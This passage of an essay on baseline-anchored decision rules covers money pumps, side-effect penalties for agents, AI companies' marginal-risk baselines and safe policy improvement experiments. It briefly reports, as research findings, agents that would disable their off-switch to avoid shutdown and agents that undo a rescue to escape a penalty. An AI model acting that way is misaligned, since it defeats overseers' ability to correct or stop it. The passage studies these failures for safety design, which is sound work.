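Guaranteed improvement over a fixed baseline can't produce this cycle, because it gives each policy a single score. But it favors hedges, and this can be exploited. Suppose the warehouse manager holds E, which guarantees a gain of 1 over B. For a fee of 0.2, a broker offers to replace E with a lottery that gives A with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3. The lottery guarantees an average gain of 1⅓, or 1.13 after the fee, so the manager accepts. After the draw, the manager holds either A or C, either of which can fall 4 short of B. The broker then offers E back for a fee of 4. Paying the fee lowers E's guaranteed gain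 to −3, which is still better than −4, so the manager accepts and holds E again, having paid 4.2 in fees.

As a defence, the manager can foresee the second trade and refuse the first, which means giving up the hedge. Alternatively, the manager can commit to keeping whatever the draw produces, even though the rule would reject it afterwards. A manager who maximises expected utility needs neither defence, because the independence axiom rules out this pattern of preferences.

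The best-known money pump targets incomplete preferences. Suppose again that the probability of steady demand lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the manager can't rank A against B. The manager also can't rank B against "A minus", a policy that earns 0.5 less than A in both states. If the manager is willing to swap policies they can't rank, the broker can get them to trade A for B and then B for A minus. The manager then earns 0.5 less in both states than if they had refused both swaps.

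### Refusing to trade, and what it costs

Bewley's inertia rule stops this pump at the first step. B is no better than A under at least one prior, so the manager keeps A. Each swap the manager accepts raises the average under every prior, so no series of swaps can leave them worse off than when they began.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth once used a similar argument to show that agents can resist exploitation without a utility function. His example is an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy, so it keeps whichever it already has. It behaves like a committee in which every member has a veto. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) similarly describes a set of priors as a board of experts who must all agree before anything changes.

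Four years later, Wentworth's *Why Not Subagents?* retracted the argument because the committee misses gains that every member wants. Suppose the warehouse manager runs B and can reach E only by first switching to A. E is better than B under every prior, but the manager refuses the first switch because A averages 0.8 less than B at one end of the range. A manager already running A would refuse the switch to E, because E averages 7 less than A at the other end.

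The result also depends on the order of offers. The manager takes whichever of D and E comes first and then refuses the other, because the priors disagree about which is better.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* describes the disagreement as one between two standards. Inertia meets the weaker standard, that nobody can pump money out of the agent, but not the stronger one, that the agent takes every certain gain.

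According to Wentworth's retraction, an agent with such gaps in its ranking also has a reason to fill them. Suppose that half the time the manager is running B and someone offers A, and half the time the manager is running A and someone offers E. Refusing both offers leaves the manager with B half the time and A half the time. Accepting both leaves them with A half the time and E half the time, which is better by 0.6 at one end of the range and 0.9 at the other. So by Bewley's test, a manager who could commit in advance would choose to accept both. If one offer is more common than the other, the manager can accept the more common one only some of the time, so that A turns up as often as before. Repeating this would eventually produce an agent that maximises a single utility function. That is a problem for Elliott Thornley's proposal to use gaps in an agent's preferences to make it safe to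 shut down.

*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that the argument is not rigorous. The argument assumes that the committee members agree on how often each offer will come, which is a strong assumption when the members are priors that by definition give different predictions. The agent also has to ignore future offers when it trades but consider them when it commits. This would be odd in a person, but it makes sense if a designer or a training process shapes the agent beforehand.

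Other critics deny that money pumps alone can prove anything about rationality. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions, and that a crucial assumption in the argument for complete preferences is probably false. An agent could, for example, refuse any option that is worse than one it has already given up. The manager who swapped A for B would then turn down A minus, and the pump would fail even without inertia.

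The philosopher Johan Gustafsson replies that the agent has no reason to turn down the second offer, because by then A is no longer available and A minus is no worse than any remaining option. His argument relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The principle also counts against inertia when switching is free, because which policy is already running is then only a fact about the past.

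Separability is more persuasive for a person deliberating at the second offer than for a designer choosing a policy. The designer can compare whole policies, see that remembering past offers prevents a sure loss, and build that memory in. But the designer can also see the sure gains that an agent would miss through inertia. Comparing whole policies therefore weakens the money-pump objection and strengthens the objection about missed gains.

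### When learning reverses a plan

A person with a single prior who plans how to respond to each piece of evidence that might arrive will still want to follow that plan after updating by Bayes' rule. This property is called dynamic consistency, and anchored and worst-case rules often lack it.

An agent that uses minimax regret can abandon its plan even if it learns nothing new. In an example from Halpern and Leung, a diner is allergic to either MSG or basil but doesn't know which. The Italian food contains basil and the Chinese stir-fry contains MSG, while plain rice is safe but dull. Beforehand, the diner plans to go to the Chinese restaurant and order rice, because that plan has the smallest maximum regret, 5. Once the diner is there, Italian food is no longer an option, and the maximum regret is now 3 for the rice and 2 for the stir-fry, so the diner orders the stir-fry.

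New evidence can also reverse a plan made with a set of priors. Bastianello and colleagues imagine three scenarios for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Experts agree that the low scenario has a probability of 1/3, but don't know how the remaining 2/3 divides between medium and high. Suppose policy F succeeds in the low and high scenarios, and policy G in the medium and high ones. G's chance of success is 2/3, whereas F's could be as low as about 1/3, so a planner who looks at the worst prior picks G. If research then rules out the high scenario, the planner switches to F, because F still has at least a 1/3 chance of success while G's could be close to zero. If the research instead rules out the low and medium scenarios, both policies are certain to succeed. The planner could therefore have predicted that G would never look better than F after the research.

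Guaranteed improvement over the set of priors reverses its ranking in the same way if the baseline has the same value in every scenario, because it then ranks options as maximin does. Bewley's preferences do not reverse, because the experts disagree about F and G both before and after the research. A planner with some other policy in force therefore has no reason to switch between F and G at either stage. Bastianello and colleagues note that, in general, these preferences stay consistent when each prior is updated separately, and that inconsistency arises when maximin is used to rank the options they leave unranked.

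An agent that updates each of its priors separately may learn nothing. Suppose a passer-by tells the cupcake robot that the first 100 cakes are intact, which is more likely if only one cake broke than if ten did. One of the robot's two priors assigns probability 1 to one broken cake and the other assigns probability 1 to ten, so the update changes neither. Halpern and Leung point out that the robot would also learn nothing from hearing that 990 cakes were intact. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* describes the extreme case, in which an agent that starts with every possible prior still has every possible prior after updating, as long as the data could have occurred in every state.

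### Repairs and their price

Halpern and Leung's remedy is to give each prior a weight. The agent multiplies each prior's expected regret by its weight and minimises the largest product:

$$\min_a\ \max_{p\in P}\ \alpha_p\sum_s p(s)\,\text{Regret}(a,s)$$

If all the weights start at 1, then after evidence E they become

$$\alpha_p=\frac{p(E)}{\max_{q\in P} q(E)}$$

The chance that the first 100 cakes are intact is 0.9 if one cake broke and about 0.35 if ten did. The ten-cake prior's weight therefore falls to about 0.39, and the largest weighted regret from continuing falls from 10,000 to about 3,900. Checking still has a weighted regret of 4,999, which is now higher, so the robot continues. If the same process keeps generating the evidence, the weights of all but the most accurate priors shrink towards zero, and the rule approaches expected utility maximization.

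Epstein and Schneider's alternative is to discard any prior whose relative likelihood falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the robot would discard the ten-cake prior after hearing about the 100 cakes. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot would keep it at full strength. Using weights avoids this sudden jump and the arbitrary threshold that causes it.

Weights solve the problem of learning, but they don't remove menu dependence or stop the diner from abandoning the rice. The diner could avoid the reversal by reasoning backwards. They would foresee ordering the stir-fry, drop the rice from their plans, and go to the Italian restaurant. This makes the plan credible, but the diner loses the option that looked best at the start. Halpern and Leung also found it unclear whether regret should then be measured against all the original plans or only the credible ones. Both give the same answer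 in their example, but not in general.

Bastianello and colleagues instead add experts to the board until the maximin choice no longer reverses. Each new expert combines one original expert's view of what the research will find with another's view of what would follow. In the climate example, one expert on the enlarged board thinks G will almost never succeed, while F's chance is still at least 1/3, so the planner picks F from the start. A serious drawback is that this creates wide disagreement where the original experts agreed. They all gave the low scenario a probability of 1/3, but on the enlarged board it ranges from about 1/9 to 1. Each added expert can also veto a change, so a planner who follows the inertia rule will keep the status quo more often.

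*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* proposes a compromise for people who can predict their data better than they can describe the world. A development economist may have no believable prior over everything that determines the effect of a cash-transfer programme, but may know from past studies what results to expect. The economist assigns probabilities to the possible results, decides how to act after each one by any method, such as guarding against the worst case in a confidence region, and averages over the results. The plan is consistent because the economist works out each later choice first. However, this approach requires a probability distribution over the data, and the plan may no longer minimize maximum regret, which was the reason for choosing minimax regret.

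## Which baseline to use, and who chooses it

In the warehouse example, guaranteed improvement would keep A, C, D or E if that policy were already running. It would replace only B, because B is the only policy that another one beats in both states. The starting policy can matter much more than any change the rule makes afterwards. At the original probabilities, switching from B to E gains 1.7 on average, while a warehouse that starts with A earns 8.8 more than one that starts with C.

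### Penalties for side effects

Researchers have studied the choice of baseline most closely for agents that might damage things their reward does not mention. In the earlier example, Alice forgot to tell the household robot about the vase in its way, and no designer can list everything a robot should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a general penalty for changing the world:

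$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1},s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the situation after the agent acts, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline situation, d measures how far apart they are, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds the robot would save by walking through the vase, but not the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

One simple choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline situation. But any irreversible act brings that measure to its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all situations:

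$$d(s_t,s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

R(x; y) is 1 if the agent is already in y, falls with the number of steps from x to y, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. Suppose situations differ only in which of several vases are intact, and ignore the number of steps. Breaking one vase makes half of all situations unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75. So the penalty grows with the damage, though each further broken vase adds only half as much as the one before.

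Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the highest return the agent could still earn on goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

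Suppose a factory robot has three other goals, worth 10, 10 and 20 if it waits. A shortcut that wrecks a machine changes these values to 10, 4 and 12, a total change of 14. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 14/40, or about 0.23. A detour changes the values by a total of only 2, for a penalty of about 0.03, so the robot takes the detour unless the shortcut earns at least 0.2 more.

The other goals need not resemble what the designer wants. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough, because a broken machine or a trapped crate makes many different goals harder to achieve. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later used a single random goal in much larger simulated worlds, and the agent still finished its task while avoiding many side effects.

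Attainable utility preservation penalises increases in ability as well as decreases, to discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown. An agent cannot pursue goals once it is switched off, so if it expects people to switch it off, disabling the switch increases its abilities compared with doing nothing. A penalty on decreases alone would let it disable the switch without penalty.

### Three baselines and two conveyor belts

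Both methods need a baseline situation, and there are three common choices:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until now but did nothing at this step.

Krakovna and colleagues use a sushi restaurant to test the starting state as a baseline. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent has to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly with or without touching the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state. An agent that has to preserve that state therefore takes the dish off the belt, which the researchers call interference.

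The inaction baseline prevents interference, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it causes a different problem, called offsetting, when a vase is on the belt and will break at the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. If it had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent incurs a penalty at every step while the vase stays intact. To avoid that penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break.

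Stepwise inaction penalizes the agent only once for moving the vase, at the step when it moves it. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent has nothing to offset.

The experiments matched this reasoning. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour, relative reachability scored 0 in the sushi restaurant with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two baselines. It also scored 0 in the vase task with the inaction baseline, unless the measure ignored how many steps it takes to undo a change. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi restaurant and 0.98 in the vase task, so using a penalty with a badly chosen baseline was worse than using no penalty.

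Turner and colleagues ran similar tests with attainable utility preservation, changing only the baseline:

| Baseline | Avoids trapping a crate or hitting a person | Leaves a passing pallet alone | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Leaves the off-switch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starting state | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

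The off-switch result for the starting state may depend on details of the set-up, since every penalty with that baseline left the switch alone in Krakovna and colleagues' version. The worlds are also tiny, and the researchers built them to expose particular faults.

Turner and colleagues explain the baselines by the assumptions behind them. The starting state is a good guide if people have already arranged the world as they want it. Inaction is a good guide if people have set up processes that will keep producing what they want, such as a belt that delivers sushi. Stepwise inaction is a good guide if people will go on adjusting those processes in response to what the agent does.

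### When doing nothing is a poor guide

Offsetting is sometimes what people want. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, where the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel that penalty. Under the inaction baseline, it would close the door, but it would also put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither baseline is satisfactory. The agent should undo changes that were only a means to its task, such as an open door, and keep those that were the point of it, such as an unbroken vase, but it cannot distinguish the two from the baseline alone.

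A designer could allow offsetting and keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. The agent would then leave the rescued vase alone, but it would also have a reason to resist being switched off, because that would end the reward.

Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for driving, because a car whose computer does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent with the stepwise baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but the designer would then have to define a sensible default for every task.

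*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that the baseline need not be safe, because it only separates what the agent causes from what would happen anyway. That is reasonable for a cleaning robot that passes a leaking pipe, but much less so for a system whose job is to keep the car on the road, because people count a crash as something the system did.

Even "doing nothing" can be hard to define. Tests of side effects in language-model agents mostly cover actions that change something, but *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) considers tasks in which just reading an item can prevent a change the agent needs to make later. An agent that treats reading as harmless would use the wrong baseline in such tasks.

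In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the expected value of the whole future without the agent as the baseline that separates benefit from harm. They object to measuring an agent only against the best possible policy, as regret does, because an agent can fall far short of the best and still do a lot of good. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below their baseline without causing a catastrophe, so they add a lower reference point, the value of a future unrelated to what people want. If the future without the agent is worth 60 and the unrelated one is worth 10, an agent that achieves 55 has lost a tenth of the difference, and one that achieves 15 has lost nine tenths.

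### Baselines that move

The stepwise baseline changes as the agent acts. Once a vase has broken, the next comparison starts from a room with a broken vase. Repeated policy updates can work the same way. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), a new driving policy replaces the current one only if a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance is above the current policy's estimated performance. The new policy then becomes the baseline for the next candidate.

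That test allows no loss, but many methods allow a small one. Suppose a policy scores 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each update has a tolerance of 0.02 and a failure probability of 0.05. After ten updates, the score could be down to 0.60 even if every update stayed within its tolerance. The probability that at least one update exceeds its tolerance can be as high as 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, or about 0.40 if the failures are independent, and there is no limit on how much such an update can lose.

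If the designer instead compares every candidate with the original policy, the floor stays at 0.78 however many updates there are. The tenth policy's safety then depends only on its own test, so with fresh data it has at most a 5% chance of being below the floor. The chance that at least one of the ten policies was below the floor while it was running can still be as high as 50%.

Keeping the first baseline has two drawbacks. If nine updates raise the score to 0.90, the tenth could lower it to 0.78 and still pass. A designer can prevent this by requiring each candidate to score no more than 0.02 below either the original policy or the current one. The designer also needs up-to-date information about a policy that no longer runs. SPIBB's guarantee, for example, assumes that the baseline produced the records.

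The failure probabilities are easier to control. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) proves a result for a whole series of updates that holds with probability at least one minus the sum of their failure probabilities. A designer who allows 0.025 for the first update and halves the allowance each time therefore never exceeds 0.05 in total. The tenth update is allowed about 0.00005. Under standard bounds, meeting that limit takes roughly three times as much data as a single test at 0.05.

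AI companies face the same choice when they assess how dangerous a new model is. The absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to estimate, so they often assess marginal risk, the increase over some baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) contrasts standards fixed at one point in time with marginal-risk baselines. If each new model may add 10% to the risk from the models already available, the total risk could be 2.6 times as high after ten models, whereas a limit fixed at 10% above the 2023 level would stay the same. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that without a shared and stable baseline, the absolute risk from all models together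 could rise undetected.

Some companies use a baseline that depends on what their competitors release. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided that the reduction did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

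The argument for a baseline that follows competitors is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same help from another. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can seldom verify how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work. Some harms, such as bad health advice, also grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. They contrast this baseline with a European transport rule that requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The transport baseline rises as the technology gets safer, but one that follows competitors can fall, and the least careful competitor has the most influence over it.

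### Baselines estimated from records

A hospital's records show what its doctors did, but the policy they followed is usually not written down. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates that policy from how often the doctors chose each treatment. If they gave treatment W in 208 of 400 recorded cases of one type, the estimated baseline gives W with probability 0.52 in such cases. A method such as SPIBB then uses the estimate in place of the true baseline.

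The estimate weakens the guarantee. If the original method had tolerance ζ and failure probability δ, the new ones are

$$\hat\zeta=\zeta+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}},\qquad \hat\delta=\delta+2\delta'$$

N is the number of complete histories in the records, such as whole courses of treatment, and δ′ is a further failure probability that the designer chooses. Recording more entries per patient does not shrink the added term, because entries from the same history depend on one another.

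With 50 situations, four actions, 2,000 histories and δ′ = 0.05, the added term is 0.78 times the largest possible return, too large to be useful. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 122,000 histories. Simão and colleagues explain that raising SPIBB's threshold cannot help, because if it did, someone could take an empty set of records, pretend that a perfect policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of matching that policy.

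The method does much better in practice than the bound suggests. The table gives average returns in a simulated helicopter task and, in brackets, the share of trained policies that beat the true baseline's average.

| Policy | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Neural network's estimate of the baseline | 1.47 (0.2%) | 1.88 (3.2%) |
| Soft bootstrapping with the true baseline | 2.99 (99.0%) | 3.54 (100%) |
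| Soft bootstrapping with the estimate | 2.48 (76.0%) | 3.30 (99.6%) |
| Ordinary deep reinforcement learning | −0.77 (0.1%) | 0.25 (7.6%) |

With few records, almost a quarter of the policies trained from an estimate of the baseline did worse than the baseline they were supposed to improve on. The estimate was inaccurate, so staying close to it gave less protection than staying close to the true baseline.

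Sometimes nobody knows how well the current process works, even if its rules are written down. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for deciding whether an AI system should replace an existing process, notes that true outcomes are often delayed or unknowable, and that people regard many old systems as safe only by convention. It therefore compares the old and new systems without estimating the absolute risk of either. This can show that the new system is no worse than the old one, but not that either is acceptable.

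### The objection to privileging a default

The essay *Better difference-making views* objects to singling out any option for comparison. Its target is difference-making risk aversion, which subtracts the value of a default option D from the value of each option A in every state and gives extra weight to losses:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(A-D)\big],\qquad u\ \text{increasing and concave}$$

According to the essay, someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to treat inaction, or business as usual, as special. The rule also penalises differences that should not matter. For example, if small disturbances in the air decide whether a tornado forms, the rule would penalise an action that changes when tornadoes form but not how often.

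| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 (tornado) | 1 (no tornado) |
| Action | 1 (no tornado) | 0 (tornado) |

Each state has probability 1/2, so both options have the same chance of a tornado. But compared with the default, the action gains 1 in one state and loses 1 in the other. If losses count double, it scores −0.5 and the default scores 0. Adding a benefit of 0.3 in both states raises the action's score only to −0.05, so the rule still rejects it. Almost any action has effects like these, so the rule tends to favour doing nothing.

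Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem for side-effect penalties. In a chaotic world, any movement eventually changes the weather, so a strong penalty stops the agent from acting at all. A penalty weak enough to let it act may also let it cause real damage. Measuring the agent's ability to pursue broad goals should help, because a change in the weather need not make those goals harder to achieve, but this depends on choosing suitable goals.

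The objection is weaker against Petrik and colleagues' rule and Bewley's, because these compare averages under each model or prior. If every model gives both options an even chance of a tornado, the tornado risk cancels out, and the benefit of 0.3 justifies the action. The problem returns when the models disagree about which option is worse. The essay's example is a campaign to change people's diets, which could greatly increase or decrease the number of wild animals. Either change could be good or bad, depending on what the animals' lives are like. If the set includes models in which the harm to wild animals outweighs the campaign's direct benefits, both rules select the default.

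Changing the baseline does not remove the difficulty. The essay suggests comparing each option with a random choice among all of them, so that no option gets special treatment. In the warehouse, a random choice averages 15.2 in the first state and 4 in the second. D then has the best worst-case difference, at −1, against −1.2 for E. If A is removed, a random choice averages 13 and 5, and E wins with 0 against −2 for D. The manager no longer favours the status quo, but the choice between D and E now depends on what else is on the menu, as it can under minimax regret.

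### Reasons to favour a default anyway

One argument for using the status quo as the baseline is that people have consented to it. Patients who enter a hospital, for example, accept the risks of its usual treatment, but nobody has yet asked them about a new one. On this view the baseline isn't arbitrary, because it rests on people's permission rather than on how good the outcome is. The argument also implies that the people who bear the risk should choose the baseline, and that a developer shouldn't choose it alone. But it fails if the status quo harms people who never agreed to it, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory. It also weakens as the risks of the status quo grow, since people who accepted a 1% risk may not have accepted a 3% risk.

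Another reply is that people understand the baseline better than they understand the alternatives. This reply holds up fairly well when the status quo is harmful but stable, because good measurements reveal the harm and make it easier to justify an alternative. If the current policy is known to earn 2 and a new one earns between 3 and 9, the guaranteed-improvement rule switches to the new one. Understanding helps less when the status quo is getting worse, because the records describe conditions that no longer hold. It doesn't help at all when the baseline is a process that people merely assume to be safe.

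Being able to return to the baseline if a change goes badly is a reason to experiment while keeping the old policy available, though the defender may offer it as a reason for caution. It supports caution only about changes that would prevent a return, which relative reachability tries to measure. If the status quo is harmful, being able to restore it has little value. If it is deteriorating, waiting may itself cause irreversible harm, as when a species dies out while its protectors study the options.

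A forecast baseline can account for a decline. Suppose the current policy earns 10 this year and 1 less each year after that, while a replacement would earn a steady 7. Compared with a snapshot of this year, the replacement loses 3 a year. Compared with the forecast, it earns 70 over ten years instead of 55. Marklund and colleagues' baseline is a forecast of this kind. However, an agent that does nothing about a steady harm still matches the forecast, so it needs another standard to judge the harm unacceptable. Whoever makes the forecast also influences the baseline. For example, a company that predicts its rivals will release a dangerous model anyway sets itself a very low baseline.

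## What anchoring on a baseline costs and saves in experiments

An anchor worsens results when the baseline is poor and a better policy was achievable, and improves them when the designer would otherwise have trusted misleading records. Laroche and colleagues measured both effects when they introduced SPIBB, the method that copies the baseline wherever records are scarce, and researchers still reuse their tests.

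### A walk across a grid

In the first test, an agent walks across a 5 × 5 grid from the bottom left corner to the top right. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. It earns a reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. The best policy has an average return of 0.6, about what an agent would earn by always arriving in 10 steps. The baseline averages 0.4, equivalent to always arriving in roughly 18 steps.

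In each of 100,000 runs, the researchers generated new records with the baseline, trained a policy with each method, and calculated each policy's true average return. They report the mean over all runs and over the worst 1%. The worst 1% matters because a hospital has only one set of records to learn from, which may be an unlucky one.

| Method | Average result | Worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the estimated model | Better than the baseline, but far from the best policy | Catastrophic, sometimes even with much data |
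| Maximin over an uncertainty set | Worse than trusting the model | Too low to appear on the chart |
| Subtract a penalty for rarely tried actions | Among the best, if well tuned | Catastrophic with small datasets |
| SPIBB, strict version | Slightly behind the best | Safe, except for small losses with a low threshold and ten recorded walks |
| SPIBB, looser version | Among the best | Better than the baseline |

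Trusting the estimated model fails because the baseline takes some actions very rarely. Suppose the records contain a single attempt to move down from some cell, and on that attempt the agent slipped and went up. In the estimated model, choosing "down" in that cell then always moves the agent up. Choosing "up" works only 75% of the time, so the computed policy chooses "down" to go up, and the agent nearly always goes the wrong way.

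More data can make this worse at first. If the baseline takes an action once in 1,000 visits to a cell, the chance that the records contain only one or two attempts is about 10% after 100 visits, 55% after 1,000 and 0.3% after 10,000. This probably explains why the average result did not rise steadily with the size of the dataset. When the researchers collected the records with a policy that moved at random, and so tried every action often, the irregularity disappeared, and 100 recorded walks were enough to make trusting the model safe.

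The maximin method produced agents that stayed in the middle of the grid and ignored the goal. Its uncertainty set allows for errors in both the rewards and the moves, and the errors are largest where records are scarce. Paths through little-known cells therefore score poorly in the worst case. The middle scored best because the baseline had spent most of its time there. The agents failed the method's safety test every time, so a user who followed the instructions would have kept the baseline.

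Penalizing rarely tried actions can make an agent cautious without an anchor, but it works only within a narrow range of penalty weights. A weight of 0.003 gave very good average results. At 0.002 the method behaved as if it had no penalty, and at 0.004 the agent stayed in the middle of the grid. SPIBB was much less sensitive to its threshold, and raising the threshold mostly made it keep more of the baseline.

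### Good baselines and bad ones

Laroche and colleagues then generated random environments with 50 situations and four actions, and built baselines for each. The baselines' performance ranged from one tenth to nine tenths of the way from acting at random to acting optimally.

Anchoring on the poorest baseline hurt performance. Trusting the estimated model and penalising rare actions gave the best results, both on average and in the worst runs. SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets and matched these results only with larger ones. Nearly any change improves a policy that is close to random, so copying it gives very little protection.

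With the best baseline, the average results were close together, but only the two versions of SPIBB stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs. "Safe" here allows for a small loss. On a scale where the baseline scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, Laroche and colleagues still count −0.5 as good, because it is a loss of only half the already small gap between the two.

A defender of expected utility would expect this pattern, because how closely a designer follows a policy should depend on how good the policy is. A designer who knows that the current policy is barely better than random has little reason to copy it. But the experiments do not test the strongest form of expected utility, because none of the methods combined the records with a prior over models. The experiments also do not test guaranteed improvement. Laroche and colleagues left out Petrik and colleagues' approximation to that rule,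 partly because in these tasks it would have amounted to trusting the estimated model.

The looser version of SPIBB, which can drop a rare action but not use it more, usually does better than the strict version. In the grid, the strict version did slightly better when the records came from the random policy. This supports the explanation that the looser version usually benefits from dropping actions that a sensible baseline takes rarely because they are bad.

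In a larger test, a neural network steered a simulated helicopter using nine combinations of thrust. The baseline was a partly trained network, and the datasets contained 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst tenth of runs got the lowest possible score. With SPIBB, the average was better than the baseline's at thresholds of 1 or more, and the worst tenth was better at thresholds of 8 or more. The advantage was smaller without noise in the environment, because the baseline then flew better and was harder to improve on.

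### Eight million visits

The thresholds in these experiments are tiny compared with what the theory requires. Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier result about a designer who has no anchor and simply optimises the estimated model. To be confident of losing at most ζ, the designer needs at least this many records of every action in every situation:

$$N=\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

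The grid has 25 situations, one per cell, and four actions. With a discount factor of 0.95, a maximum return of 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the fraction equals 320,000 and the logarithm 25.6. The designer therefore needs about 8.2 million records of each action in each cell. If the baseline takes some action on 1% of its visits to a cell, it would have to visit that cell about 820 million times to produce enough records of that action.

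SPIBB does not require this of every action, but its guarantee is informative only if its threshold is also very high. The experiments used thresholds of roughly 5 to 20. At 20, SPIBB's theorem allows for an error of 128 in the grid, where no policy can fall more than 0.4 below the baseline, so the theorem does not explain the good results. The results are evidence that copying the baseline works in simulated tasks, where researchers can calculate the true return of every policy. A hospital can't do that, so it would have to pick a threshold by judgement.

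Tighter statistical bounds help most in large problems. Wienhöft and colleagues derived the tightest bound so far, according to *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025). In the grid, which has 25 situations, this bound reduces the threshold needed for an allowance of 0.1 from about 33 million under SPIBB's original theorem to about 13 million. With 1,000 situations, the threshold falls from about 900 million to about 22 million. Even the reduced thresholds are far beyond any realistic dataset.

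### Using more than the counts

Engelen and colleagues reduce the need for data by using what the designer knows about the environment's structure. In the grid, the chances of slipping are the same in every cell. A designer who knows this, but not the chances themselves, can estimate them by pooling the records from all the cells. In the grid and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, pooling made SPIBB more than 100 times as data-efficient.

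The program also removes some actions before using any records. For each action, it calculates the best return the action could possibly lead to, based only on which moves are possible. If that is lower than the return the agent could be certain of by acting differently, no optimal policy takes the action. This made SPIBB about 100 times as data-efficient in two other tasks and made no difference in the remaining three. A more exact version was impractical. One solver took six hours to check a single action in a single situation, and another had not finished after twelve.

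A drawback of pooling is that one unlucky estimate affects many situations at once. In three of the five tasks, some of the 1,024 runs fell below the baseline, and the losses were larger with pooling than without it. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the losses in rock-paper-scissors. Every loss was within the formal tolerance, but this is weak reassurance because the tolerance was wide. It was about 2,895 in a taxi-driving task, and in rock-paper-scissors it was 41 at the threshold of 200 and 19 at 1,000.

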